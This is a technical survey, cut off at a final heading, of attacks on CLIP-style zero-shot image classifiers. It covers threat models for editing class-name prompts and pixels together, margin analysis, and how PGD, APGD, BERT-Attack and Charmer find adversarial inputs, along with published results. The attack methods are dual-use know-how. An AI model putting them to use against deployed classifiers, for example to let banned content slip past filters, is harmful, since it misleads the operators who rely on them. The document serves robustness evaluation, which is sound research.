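# Adversarial robustness of zero-shot image classifiers when images and class names are attacked together

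## How a zero-shot classifier uses images and class names, and where it can be attacked

A zero-shot image classifier sorts images into classes given only as written names, without training on labelled examples of those classes. A user writes a list such as "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the model returns the name that best fits a photograph. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. An attacker can tamper with the class names as well as the image, because the names are also an input, unlike in an ordinary image classifier. A small, deliberately chosen change to either one can make the answer wrong. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct under such changes. Researchers have mostly measured CLIP's robustness by altering only the images, and far less often by altering images and names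 together.

Most robustness research still uses CLIP, although it is no longer the most accurate model of its type. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) lists image generation, video understanding and image segmentation among the applications built on CLIP. Any weakness in CLIP's two networks may carry over to these applications.

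### From captions to a classifier

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, networks that turn images and sentences into vectors (embeddings) in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both from scratch on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text. It then adjusts both encoders to increase the similarity of the N true pairs and decrease that of the N² − N false pairs. With a batch of 32,768, each image has one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones. This method, called contrastive learning, doesn't require anyone to assign the images to a fixed set of classes.

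Classification reuses this matching ability. For an image x and K class names, it runs as follows:

1. The image encoder turns x into a vector. Dividing that vector by its length gives v, which has length one.
2. A template such as "a photo of a cat" turns each name into a sentence, the class prompt. The text encoder turns each of the K prompts into a vector, and the same division gives w(1), …, w(K).
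3. The dot product s(k) = w(k) · v is the cosine similarity between the image and prompt k. It lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors.
4. The predicted class is the k with the largest s(k).

To get probabilities, the model divides the similarities by a positive number τ, the temperature, and applies the softmax function:

p(k) = exp(s(k)/τ) / [exp(s(1)/τ) + … + exp(s(K)/τ)]

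The temperature τ doesn't change which class wins, only how uneven the probabilities are. Suppose a photograph of a cat has similarity 0.27 to the cat prompt, 0.24 to the dog prompt and 0.16 to the truck prompt (invented figures). At τ = 0.07, where Radford and colleagues started training, the probabilities are about 54%, 35% and 11%. Training then adjusts τ but keeps it at or above 0.01, and at 0.01 the same similarities give the cat 95%. Like some other papers, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) prints the rule without τ, which taken literally gives 35%, 34% and 31%. Anyone who computes an attack from these probabilities therefore needs to know which version the code uses.

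With this procedure, the best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. Later models with the same two-encoder design are more accurate. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.0% for Google's SigLIP 2 on the ImageNet validation images, against 77.0% for CLIP.

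### The class names are the weights

Step 3 computes the similarities as a matrix product Wv, where the rows of W are the K prompt vectors. A conventional image classifier ends in the same kind of layer, with one row of weights per class, but learns those rows from labelled images. In CLIP, the text encoder produces these rows from the class names. Radford and colleagues describe the result as a linear classifier without a bias term, and the text encoder as a "hypernetwork", a network that outputs the weights of another. Editing a class name therefore changes the classifier's weights.

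Radford and colleagues compute the rows once, cache them and reuse them for all later images. A tampered row is therefore used for every image until somebody recomputes it, whereas a change to an image affects at most the decision about that image. The classifier also compares each row's score with the others, so an edit to the dog prompt can turn a correct "cat" into "dog" even when the photograph and the cat prompt are unchanged.

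Char and colleagues train a linear probe by fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors, using labelled examples and no prompts. The probe has the same mathematical form as the zero-shot classifier, but the rows of its weight matrix don't come from sentences, so it can't be attacked through text.

Changes in wording affect accuracy even when they aren't meant to cause errors. Volkov and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 on the ImageNet validation images and changed only the class names. Accuracy was 81.08% with the dataset's original names, which come from the lexical database WordNet, and 83.48% with names that OpenAI had rewritten for clarity. The template also affected accuracy, which was 83.97% with "a bad photo of the …" and 80.01% with "a … in a video game". Accuracy on a single class can vary much more. For "polecat", the template "a origami polecat" reached 84% and no other template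 exceeded 52%, although ImageNet contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class are correctly labelled, so this case is unusual. An attacker would search for the wording that causes the most errors.

Many evaluations average the embeddings of several prompts per class, which changes the effect of a text edit. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues averaged 80 different prompts for each class and gained 3.5 points over the single default prompt. With this setup, changing the class name alters all 80 prompts, while editing one finished prompt alters only one of the 80 embeddings in the average. Results from a single-prompt classifier therefore may not hold for one that averages prompts.

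### The margin

The margin is the image's similarity to the true class prompt minus its similarity to the closest rival prompt. The answer is wrong when the margin falls below zero. In the example above, the margin is 0.27 − 0.24 = 0.03. The truck prompt does not affect the margin as long as its similarity to the image stays below the dog prompt's.

In vector form, the margin is v · (w(true) − w(rival)). *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) uses the same expression for the image side. If the image vector shifts by Δv, the margin changes by Δv · (w(true) − w(rival)), so only the part of the shift that lies along the difference between the two prompt vectors affects the margin. If the true prompt's vector shifts by Δw, the margin changes by v · Δw. The table below continues the made-up example with an image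 attack and a text attack that each reduce the margin by 0.02.

| Similarity to | Clean | Image changed | Cat prompt changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat prompt | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| dog prompt | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| truck prompt | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **Margin** | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Each attack fails alone, but the two succeed together, so someone who ran only the first two tests would count this photograph as robust. The table only adds the two losses. A real model has a further term, Δv · Δw, which appears only when both inputs change and can help or hinder the attacker.

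Some margins are tiny even without an attack. Because v has length one, the margin cannot exceed the distance between the two prompt vectors, so classes with nearly synonymous names can have only small margins between them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) documents several such pairs in ImageNet. For example, "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, labelled 44.6% of the laptop training images as notebooks and 35.8% as laptops. Two other classes, a bird and a machine, are both called "crane" in WordNet. If their prompts were identical, their prompt vectors would be too, and the margin between them would be zero for every image.

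### Adversarial examples, budgets and accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a limit called the budget, so that the model's answer becomes wrong. For images, *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an image z that the classifier assigns to the wrong class, where no pixel value of z differs from the original image x by more than the budget ε.

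Digital images usually store each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the model works with these numbers divided by 255. A budget of ε = 1/255 therefore lets an attacker change each stored number by at most 1, so a red value of 120 can become 119 or 121. The attacker can change all the values at once, and the standard input of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 of them. This is why a change too faint for a person to notice can still move the image vector a long way.

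Text can't be changed as gradually as an image, because a letter either changes or it doesn't. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) let an attacker insert, delete or replace at most k characters. At k = 1, "truck" may become "truc" or "trucks". Other researchers count replaced tokens, the words or word fragments that a text encoder splits a sentence into.

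Researchers usually assume that the attacker has white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients, which show how the error responds to a small change in each pixel. *TAME* (2026), a paper on defending CLIP at test time, states this assumption explicitly, as do Xing and colleagues. The condition is deliberately harsh, so that a defence that survives it doesn't succeed merely because the attacker lacks knowledge of the model.

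Clean accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image that the model already gets wrong counts as wrong in both, so an unprotected model's robust accuracy is in practice no higher than its clean accuracy. Cui and colleagues report that unmodified CLIP has a mean clean accuracy of 65.60% over 16 datasets and a robust accuracy of 0.35% under image attack at ε = 2/255. Half that budget lowers accuracy nearly as much on many datasets. Fu and Zhang (2026) report in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* that an image attack at 1/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy from 83.9% to 0.7% on photographs of food, and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101, a set of everyday object categories.

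Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced them. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

### Three different evaluations

Because the classifier has two inputs, its robustness can be measured against three kinds of attack. An image attack changes only the pixels, a text attack changes one or more class prompts but not the image, and a joint attack changes both for the same classification decision.

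In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested image, text and joint attacks on the same classification tasks, which few others have done. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 and replace one token of text. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, unmodified CLIP had a clean accuracy of 62.28%. The text attack lowered it to 37.24%, the image attack to 4.59% and the joint attack to 2.42%. At these budgets, the image attack is clearly stronger than the text attack, though the text attack grows stronger as classes are added. Under the text attack, CLIP's accuracy was 79.74% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 13.65% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. This is probably because, with more class names, the prompt for some wrong class is closer to the correct one.

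In their CIFAR-10 results, CLIP scored 9.32% under the image attack and 11.65% under the joint attack. The strongest possible joint attack could not leave CLIP with a higher score than the strongest possible image attack, because an attacker who can change both inputs can also leave the prompts alone. The 11.65% figure must therefore overstate CLIP's true robustness to joint attack.

Robust accuracies from two different tasks do not measure robustness to a joint attack, even when one paper reports both. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attack images on ImageNet and text on AG-News, a collection of news items that the model sorts by topic. The text they alter is the news item, not a class prompt, and they never apply both attacks to the same prediction. They acknowledge that attacks optimised jointly over image and text might still succeed against their models, and that they did not study such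 attacks.

Most work on CLIP's robustness has kept the class prompts fixed. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the image encoder alone then defines the classifier, so the standard attacks on image classifiers apply unchanged. Of the 16 defences in Fu and Zhang's summary table, only the method of Zhou and colleagues is listed as addressing attacks on both inputs. In an October 2026 paper, Cui and colleagues tested text attacks and joint attacks on retrieval, where the model matches photographs with captions, but for classification they attacked only the images.

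## Deciding what the attacker may change

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. For an image attack, the perturbation bound ε and white-box access specify most of this. A joint attack requires more decisions because the list of class prompts has K entries, all images normally share it, and changing a single letter can turn one word into another.

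### Which prompts the attacker may edit

An evaluator can let the attacker edit the true class's prompt, one rival's prompt or all K prompts. Words written inside the picture belong to the image attack because they change only pixels. Editing the true prompt lowers the first term of the margin, and editing a rival's prompt raises the second. In the made-up example of the cat photograph, the clean margin was 0.03. If an edit can shift any similarity by 0.02, attacking the cat prompt or the dog prompt alone leaves a margin of 0.01. Attacking both brings the margin to −0.01, and editing the truck prompt as well does not lower it further.

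Permission to edit all K prompts therefore adds less than it seems to, at least against a single image. The text encoder processes each prompt separately, so an edit to one leaves the other vectors alone. For a fixed image with true class y, the lowest margin the attacker can reach is

[lowest s(y) over edits of prompt y] − [highest s(j) over all rivals j and edits of prompt j].

The attacker can achieve this with two edits, one to the true class's prompt and one to the best-placed rival's. The other K − 2 prompts can stay clean, and a longer class list helps the attacker only by offering more rivals to choose from.

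The evaluator must also specify whether the budget applies to each prompt or to the whole list. On ImageNet, a budget of one character per prompt allows 1,000 edits, while one character per list allows only one. When the attack targets a single image, the per-prompt budget gives two useful edits instead of one, but the difference is far larger across a whole test set.

Editing only the true class's prompt can also spoil a test, because the one misspelt name on the list is then always the right answer. A defence could score 100% just by picking the name that looks misspelt.

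### One edited list, or a new one for each image

The attacker may rewrite the list for every image or only once for the whole test set. Let m(x, t, y) be the margin of image x with true class y under the prompt list t. A is the set of lists that the text budget allows, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With a new list for each of n images, the share of wrong answers is

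E(per image) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max[t′ ∈ A] max[|δ| ≤ ε] 1{m(xᵢ + δ, t′, yᵢ) < 0}.

If one list has to serve all the images, the maximum over lists moves outside the sum:

E(shared) = max[t′ ∈ A] (1/n) · Σᵢ max[|δ| ≤ ε] 1{m(xᵢ + δ, t′, yᵢ) < 0}.

Robust accuracy is 1 − E, and in both formulas the attacker picks the pixel change δ separately for each image. The shared attacker can never do better than the per-image attacker, who can use the best shared list for every image and switch whenever another list works better. Suppose there are two lists, one that causes errors on photographs 1 and 2 and another that causes errors on photographs 3 and 4. The per-image attacker causes errors on all four photographs, while the shared attacker causes errors on only two.

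A shared edit also has drawbacks for the attacker. Damaging the cat prompt makes photographs of cats harder to classify, but it also makes "cat" less likely to outscore "dog" on photographs of dogs, so the model may correctly classify some that it previously got wrong.

When an operator caches the prompt vectors and reuses them, the attacker must share one set of class-name edits across all images. Per-image edits require access to the list of class names each time an image arrives. They are still worth testing, because the best per-image attack gives a lower bound on accuracy under any shared attack with the same budget.

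Judging by its objective, the text attack of Zhou and colleagues suits the shared case. It searches for the replacement that moves a prompt's vector furthest from its clean position. The calculation uses no images, so one edit per class name can serve every photograph. This may not be the most harmful shared edit, however, because a vector can move a long way without moving away from the photographs of its class. If the attacker does optimise over images, a fair test requires choosing the list on one set and measuring accuracy on another, since a list tuned to the test images may owe some of its effect to chance features of that sample.

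### Who moves first, and what each part knows

If an attacker could search every combination of pixels and prompts, it wouldn't matter whether the image or the text was changed first. Practical attacks often fix one and then compute the other, so only the second can be tailored to the first. With a shared list of class names, the text naturally comes first because the list is in place before the photographs arrive. The opposite order suits a photograph that is already in circulation when the attacker gets access to the class names.

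Someone who alters photographs may not know that the list of class names contains errors, and will then compute the pixel changes against the clean prompts. The main joint attack of Zhou and colleagues is separate in this sense, because its image part uses clean prompt vectors and its text part uses no image. In a further experiment, they ran a coordinated attack, Co-Attack, which alters the text first and then uses the altered text to compute the pixel changes.

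Some defences change the input again after the attacker has changed it. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) builds on the test-time counterattack, in which the defender adds a second small perturbation to the incoming image to move the image's vector as far as possible from its position after the attack. The threat model should state whether the attacker knows about this step. The counterattack changes only the image, so it does not undo edits to the prompt.

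### Letters, tokens and vectors

The character budget k limits the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" and at distance 2 from "Haloo". *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) requires a text classifier to score the true class above every other class on all texts within distance k.

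For class names, that set of texts is small. With an alphabet of 26 letters, 179 other strings lie within one edit of "cat": 3 deletions, 75 replacements and 101 insertions. For two edits, the upper bound of Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues gives 59,049 strings. They call trying every text infeasible because the set grows exponentially with the number of edits, k, and their news items run to 844 characters. For class names at k = 1, a tester can try every edit.

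However, one edit is a large change to a short word. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) turns the distance into a similarity score by dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1. Replacing one letter gives a score of 0.67 for "cat", 0.9 for "automobile" and more than 0.99 for an 844-character news item. A result at k = 1 on news items is therefore a poor guide to the effect of one edit on class names.

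*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives each token a variable that equals 1 if the attacker replaces it and 0 otherwise, and limits the sum of these variables to k. A language model supplies the candidate replacements for each position. In most of the experiments, k is a quarter of the number of words. Zhou and colleagues use BERT-Attack to choose among ten candidates for their one-token budget, and note that the replaced token is mostly in the class name. If the name is a single token, the attack replaces the whole name with another word.

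A third option is to let the attacker change the prompt's token embeddings instead of its text. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produces training examples by adding a small shift to these embeddings, with a limit on the size of each coordinate, and using gradients to optimise the shift together with the pixels. But the shifted vectors usually match no token in the vocabulary, so an attacker could not type them into a label field and would need access to the model's internals. Small shifts also do not cover typing errors, because a typo can make the tokeniser split a word into quite different pieces, and the resulting change in the embeddings may be far outside the permitted range. High robust accuracy against embedding shifts therefore does not guarantee robustness to misspelt class names.

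Vectors that match no written word can also improve a classifier. In *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models*, Parisot, Yang and McDonagh (2023) replaced each class name with a vector fitted to labelled images and left the rest of CLIP unchanged. Across eleven datasets, accuracy on the fitted classes rose from 69.4% to 82.8%, with hand-written templates in both cases. The vector for a class name evidently has a large effect on the classifier's accuracy, which also makes it a good target for an attacker.

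### When the edited name means something else

An attack is valid only if the right answer stays the same. A pixel change of 1/255 almost never changes the right answer, but a text edit easily can. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort the conditions on text attacks into four types, which *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains briefly. The edited text should keep the meaning, contain no new grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original and not look suspicious in its context. A class name has hardly any grammar, and a Levenshtein budget limits how many characters can change. Keeping the meaning is the difficult condition, because a class name's meaning defines the class.

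When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed two character edits to captions for an image generator, some edits changed the captions' meaning. "Bear" became "beer", "stop" became "shop" and "bananas" became "bandanas", and the generator correctly drew what the new captions described. Changing "cat" to "car" in a class list leaves a photograph of a cat without a correct name. If the model predicts "dog", the evaluation records a successful attack, although the model may have interpreted every name correctly.

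To exclude such cases, they adopted a rule from Chanakya and colleagues (2024) that forbids edits that create new English words. Their program counts the words found in the English dictionary of NLTK, a language-processing library, and accepts an edit only if that count falls. For example, it accepts "A photo of a cqt" but rejects "A photo of a car" because the count stays the same.

The rule fails to catch words that are missing from the dictionary. It let "grass" become "grads" and "surf" become "smurf", which most English speakers would read as words. It is also too strict in places, since it blocks "aeroplane" as a replacement for "airplane". Applied literally, it rules out any change to some names. A model number such as "737-800" isn't in the dictionary, so no edit to it can lower the count.

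Token replacement changes the meaning more often. Hou and colleagues filter their candidates, for instance by removing antonyms, but two papers, one by Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues and the other by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, report that 56.5% of their attacks still changed the meaning of the sentence. That percentage is for whole sentences and can't be applied to class names, where the problem is probably worse. A language model could easily propose "dog" to replace "cat" in "a photo of a …", and removing antonyms wouldn't exclude it. In their human evaluation, Hou and colleagues counted an attack as valid if people still gave the text its original label, such as "negative" for a film review. A review can lose much of its content and still meet that criterion, but a class name whose meaning has changed names a different class.

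Some attacks try to preserve meaning by using a second model to score how similar two texts are. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that this model can make mistakes too, and that nobody should expect the same answer once the meaning has changed. CLIP's own text encoder would be an especially bad judge of class names, because it would reject misspellings that move the vector a long way, which are the attacks the test is meant to find. People are better judges if they are asked the right question. Morris and colleagues argue that raters should say whether the meaning is the same, not whether the texts are "similar". For example, "cat" and "car" are similar texts with different meanings.

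An edited class name can also collide with another class, as can happen with the ten names in CIFAR-10: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

| Change to the list | Edits per name | No-new-words rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck → trxck | 1 | allows it | A plain misspelling, so an error is a real failure |
| horse → house | 1 | blocks it | Photographs of horses have no correct name |
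| cat → car | 1 | blocks it | Photographs of cars fit two prompts |
| dog → drog, frog → drog | 1 | allows it | Two classes have the same prompt |
| dog → frog, frog → dog | 2 | blocks it | The two names have changed places |

Changing "cat" to "car" can reduce accuracy on "automobile", a class whose name the attacker did not change. "Car" and "automobile" are synonyms, so even a model that interprets the names correctly may assign photographs of cars to the class originally named "cat". Comparing the spelling of "car" with the other nine names would not reveal this overlap in meaning.

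"Dog" and "frog" are the only two names on the list at edit distance 2, so one edit to each can make them identical (both become "fog"). The margin between them is then always zero, as with ImageNet's two "crane" classes, and training can't separate them. If the classes are equally large, expected accuracy can't exceed 90%. If the attacker swaps the two names instead, a model that interprets every name and recognizes every image correctly scores 80%.

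An additional check can catch these collisions by requiring each edited name to stay closer in spelling to its own original than to any other original on the list. "Drog" fails because it is one edit from both "dog" and "frog". If all original names are more than 2k edits apart, no attack limited to k edits per name can violate this requirement. "Car" still passes, so the dictionary rule is still needed.

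### Who controls the class names?

An attacker who can edit the class names doesn't need clever misspellings, because renaming "cat" to "dog" could cause more errors than most one-letter attacks. In an ordinary deployment, the operator writes the class names, and an intruder who can change them can perhaps change the output too. If this were always true, the right threat model would keep the prompts clean, as *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* does.

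Class names may come from users, a supplier's catalogue or a translation rather than from the operator. Parisot and colleagues note that adding a category only requires changing the text. A reviewer would notice "dog" in place of "cat" but might miss a doubled letter, so the budget here represents the changes that would get past review.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that when CLIP models filter datasets or detect sexual content, an altered query could let unwanted images through. To approximate this case, they altered search queries for MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, under the no-new-words rule. The share of queries for which standard CLIP ranked the right photograph first fell from 49.1% to 37.3% with one edit and to 30.7% with two. Small edits to users' text can therefore do damage, but this experiment tested retrieval with clean images and did not alter class names.

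Typing errors can occur without an attacker. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) applies typos, changes of case and punctuation, shortening and paraphrase to search queries. A typist doesn't look for the most harmful letter, so the appropriate measure is the average over likely typos, not the maximum over t′. Some researchers make typos more realistic by allowing only replacements from neighbouring keys. Others protect short words and the first and last letters of longer ones, which would rule out any change to "cat". Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues tested text classifiers behind a typo corrector and found that relaxing just one such constraint could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

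Text attacks can also measure how low accuracy falls under the worst class names that a sensible person might have chosen. This matters because somebody has to choose the names, and Parisot and colleagues point out that ambiguous or highly technical ones lead to poor classification. For this test, the set A contains synonyms and alternative spellings, and the same list of names is used for every image.

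All of these replies depend on the name remaining recognisable. An attack that changes "cat" to "dog" shows only that the attacker had access to the list of class names, and doesn't test the text encoder. The replies also justify shared edits better than per-image ones. A realistic per-image attacker would have to supply both the photograph and the labels in the same request, and someone else would have to rely on the answer. One example might be a seller who uploads a picture with suggested categories to a marketplace that screens for banned goods.

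Published set-ups match these cases only in part. The joint attack of Zhou and colleagues comes closest to a worst-case test of wording, if the ten candidates really are synonyms. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reverse the usual roles in their news test, where the model compares a news item with pictures that each represent a topic. They don't apply the no-new-words rule there. None of the set-ups below combines letter-by-letter edits to class names with an attack on the photograph, which would be needed to test a mistyped or tampered label list.

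| Set-up | Text under attack | Unit of change | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, joint attack | Class prompts | One token | Worst-case wording, or plain renaming |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, news | News item | One character | Text from users, no class names involved |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, retrieval | Search query | One or two characters, no new words | Altered filter queries |
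| *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* | Search query | Typos and rewording | Honest mistakes |
| Dong and colleagues | Token embeddings of class prompts | Continuous shift | Training, or an attacker inside the model |
| *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* | None | None | Operator controls the names |

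## Running the image attack and the text attack separately

A joint evaluation starts with two tests, one that attacks only the images and one that attacks only the class prompts. Both should use the same model, test images and budgets as the joint attack. Because a joint attacker can leave either input unchanged, accuracy under the joint attack should be no higher than the lower of the two single-attack accuracies. If it is higher, the joint attack was too weak.

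The ceiling on accuracy drops further when the attacker can edit the class names separately for each image. Suppose that 50 of 100 photographs survive the image attack, 60 survive the text attack and 30 survive both. The attacker can use whichever attack works on each photograph, so accuracy under the best joint attack is at most 30%. If the attacker must use one list for all the photographs, the ceiling stays at 50%, because the attacker has to choose between the clean list and the edited one. A tester can find the lower ceiling only by saving the outcome for every photograph, since the overlap can't be calculated from the two percentages.

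### Projected gradient descent

An image attack searches for a change δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible without altering any pixel value by more than ε. *ATAC* (2025), a paper on correcting attacked images at test time, defines the problem this way and assumes that the attacker has white-box access and knows the image's correct label. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p(y), which grows as the model assigns less probability to the true class y.

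The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed as an attack in 2017. Zhou and colleagues write each step as

x(i+1) = Π[x(i) + α · sign(∇L(x(i)))].

In practice, the attack runs as follows:

1. The search starts at the clean image or at a random point within the budget.
2. The image encoder turns the current image x(i) into a vector. Comparing this vector with the clean class prompts gives the probabilities and the loss.
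3. The gradient ∇L contains one number per pixel value, which shows how fast the loss would rise if that value increased.
4. The sign function keeps only the direction, and the attack moves every value up or down by the step size α.
5. The projection Π returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one. It also keeps all values between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.
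6. The attack computes a new gradient and repeats the process.

Using only the sign of the gradient works because the budget limits each pixel value separately, so a value with a small gradient can move the full distance without restricting the others. For a small budget, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients.

The class prompts affect the direction of each step. With respect to the image vector v, the gradient is

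∇ᵥL = (1/τ) · Σ[k ≠ y] p(k) · [w(k) − w(y)].

The attack therefore pushes the image vector away from the true prompt and towards the rival prompts, each weighted by its current probability. In the earlier cat example, the dog prompt gets more than 99.9% of this weight at τ = 0.01. If the code leaves out τ, the dog prompt gets 52% and the truck prompt 48%, so nearly half of the push is towards a prompt that doesn't affect the margin. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by attacking scores that include the model's learned scale, which corresponds to 1/τ.

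### Step size, APGD and AutoAttack

The tester chooses PGD's step size and number of steps. Zhou and colleagues used 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 1/255, so the step and the budget are both 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. If the search starts at the clean image, a red value of 120 can only become 119, 120 or 121, however many steps follow. If the loss is highest at 120.4, the value may keep jumping between 120 and 121. Each step also changes all the pixel values at once, although the gradient is accurate only close to the current image. With a step of a quarter of the budget (α = ε/4), the search can reach intermediate values, but it needs eight steps to cross from one edge of the budget to the other.

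An attack that jumps around can also find an image that fools the classifier and then move away from it. If the code returns the last image, an error found at step 40 may have disappeared by step 100. For this reason, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of update in a defence, keeps the best image from all the steps.

Croce and Hein designed APGD (Auto-PGD) in 2020 to choose the step size automatically. It starts with a large step and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far. Each move also carries over part of the previous one. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

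- APGD-CE maximises the cross-entropy.
- APGD-t aims at one wrong class at a time, normally the nine most probable ones.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and needs no gradients.

APGD-t uses a loss based on the margin. In its simpler, untargeted form, this loss is

−[s(y) − s(closest rival)] / [s(highest) − s(third highest)].

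For the cat photograph, the ratio is −0.03/0.11, or about −0.27. Dividing every similarity by the temperature τ doesn't change the ratio, so a wrong temperature can't weaken this attack.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked images with APGD-CE and APGD-t at 2/255. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.4% to 0.0% for CLIP ViT-L/14, and also to 0.0% for two larger models. Zhou and colleagues used a 100-step PGD attack, which reduced the accuracy of the smaller ViT-B/32 to 0.79% on ImageNet and 9.32% on CIFAR-10. Comparing these results doesn't isolate the effect of the step size, because the PGD attack also had half the perturbation budget and targeted a different model.

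Nie and colleagues compared attacks at the same budget, 4/255, on six general datasets. With the test-time counterattack of Xing and colleagues, CLIP scored 14.7% under 50 steps of PGD but 0.6% under the APGD attack from AutoAttack. The fine-tuned image encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues scored 65.8% and 65.4%, respectively. Undefended CLIP scored 0.0% under both attacks, so testing them on undefended CLIP would not have shown that PGD was too weak to test the counterattack.

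Robust accuracy above clean accuracy is another sign of a weak attack, since the attacker would have done better by leaving the images unchanged. Nie and colleagues' own defence, CSR, compares each image with a blurred copy to detect attacks and then adjusts suspicious images. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, CSR scored 63.0% on clean images and 66.3% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

### Replacing a word with BERT-Attack

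There are no intermediate values between one word and another, so PGD can't search directly over written text. BERT-Attack, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries a short list of replacement words instead. The list comes from BERT, a language model that learned to predict missing words from their context. For a class prompt, the attack works as follows:

1. It masks each word in turn and measures how much the result changes. In "This is a photo of a cat", masking "cat" will usually have the largest effect.
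2. BERT proposes words that would fit in that position, for example "kitten", "dog" or "child".
3. The text encoder processes each new prompt, and the attack keeps the most damaging one.

The text attack runs the text encoder 17 times per prompt, once for each of the seven masked words and once for each of the ten candidates. A thousand one-word class names therefore take 17,000 runs.

The first stage can also use the image. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the masked text with both the original text and its image. A variant in the same paper that needs less computation replaces a random word. In a class prompt, this would often waste the edit on the template, which makes up six of the seven words in the example.

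Zhou and colleagues use only ten candidates from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. The short list gives the attacker fewer options, but it also limits the change in meaning to some extent, because many of the words in a longer list would name something else.

### Changing a character with Charmer

Charmer, the character-level attack of Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, chooses a position first and a character second. It treats the gaps around the letters as positions too, so "cat" has seven: three letters and four gaps. Writing in a gap inserts a character, and writing over a letter replaces it. For one edit, Charmer does the following:

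1. It puts a test character, such as a space, in each position and measures the loss.
2. It keeps the n positions with the highest loss.
3. It tries every character of the alphabet in those positions and keeps the most damaging edit.

For larger budgets, the text attack repeats the search on the edited text. Because it doesn't revise the first edit, it can miss pairs of edits that work only together.

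A text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions. With an alphabet of A characters, Charmer needs about (2L + 1) + nA runs of the text encoder, compared with (2L + 1)A for a full search. For a news item of 844 characters, 26 letters and n = 20, that is 2,209 runs instead of 43,914. The attack is still slow. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured an average of 118 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences at n = 20, and 15 seconds at n = 1.

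Class names hardly need this shortcut, because a name of up to nine letters has at most 19 positions and n = 20 covers them all. At k = 1, the tester can also try every edit, since the ten CIFAR-10 names have only 2,809 misspellings between them. After removing edits that change the meaning, the tester knows the exact worst case for each photograph when the attacker may make one edit per name. Neither PGD nor APGD can guarantee finding the worst case for pixels.

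Published results for Charmer on CLIP are for attacks on texts other than class names. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested it on AG-News, one edit to the news item lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 74.4% to 44.7%. Unlike an edit to a class name, this attack does not change the classifier's weights.

### Moving the prompt or shrinking the margin

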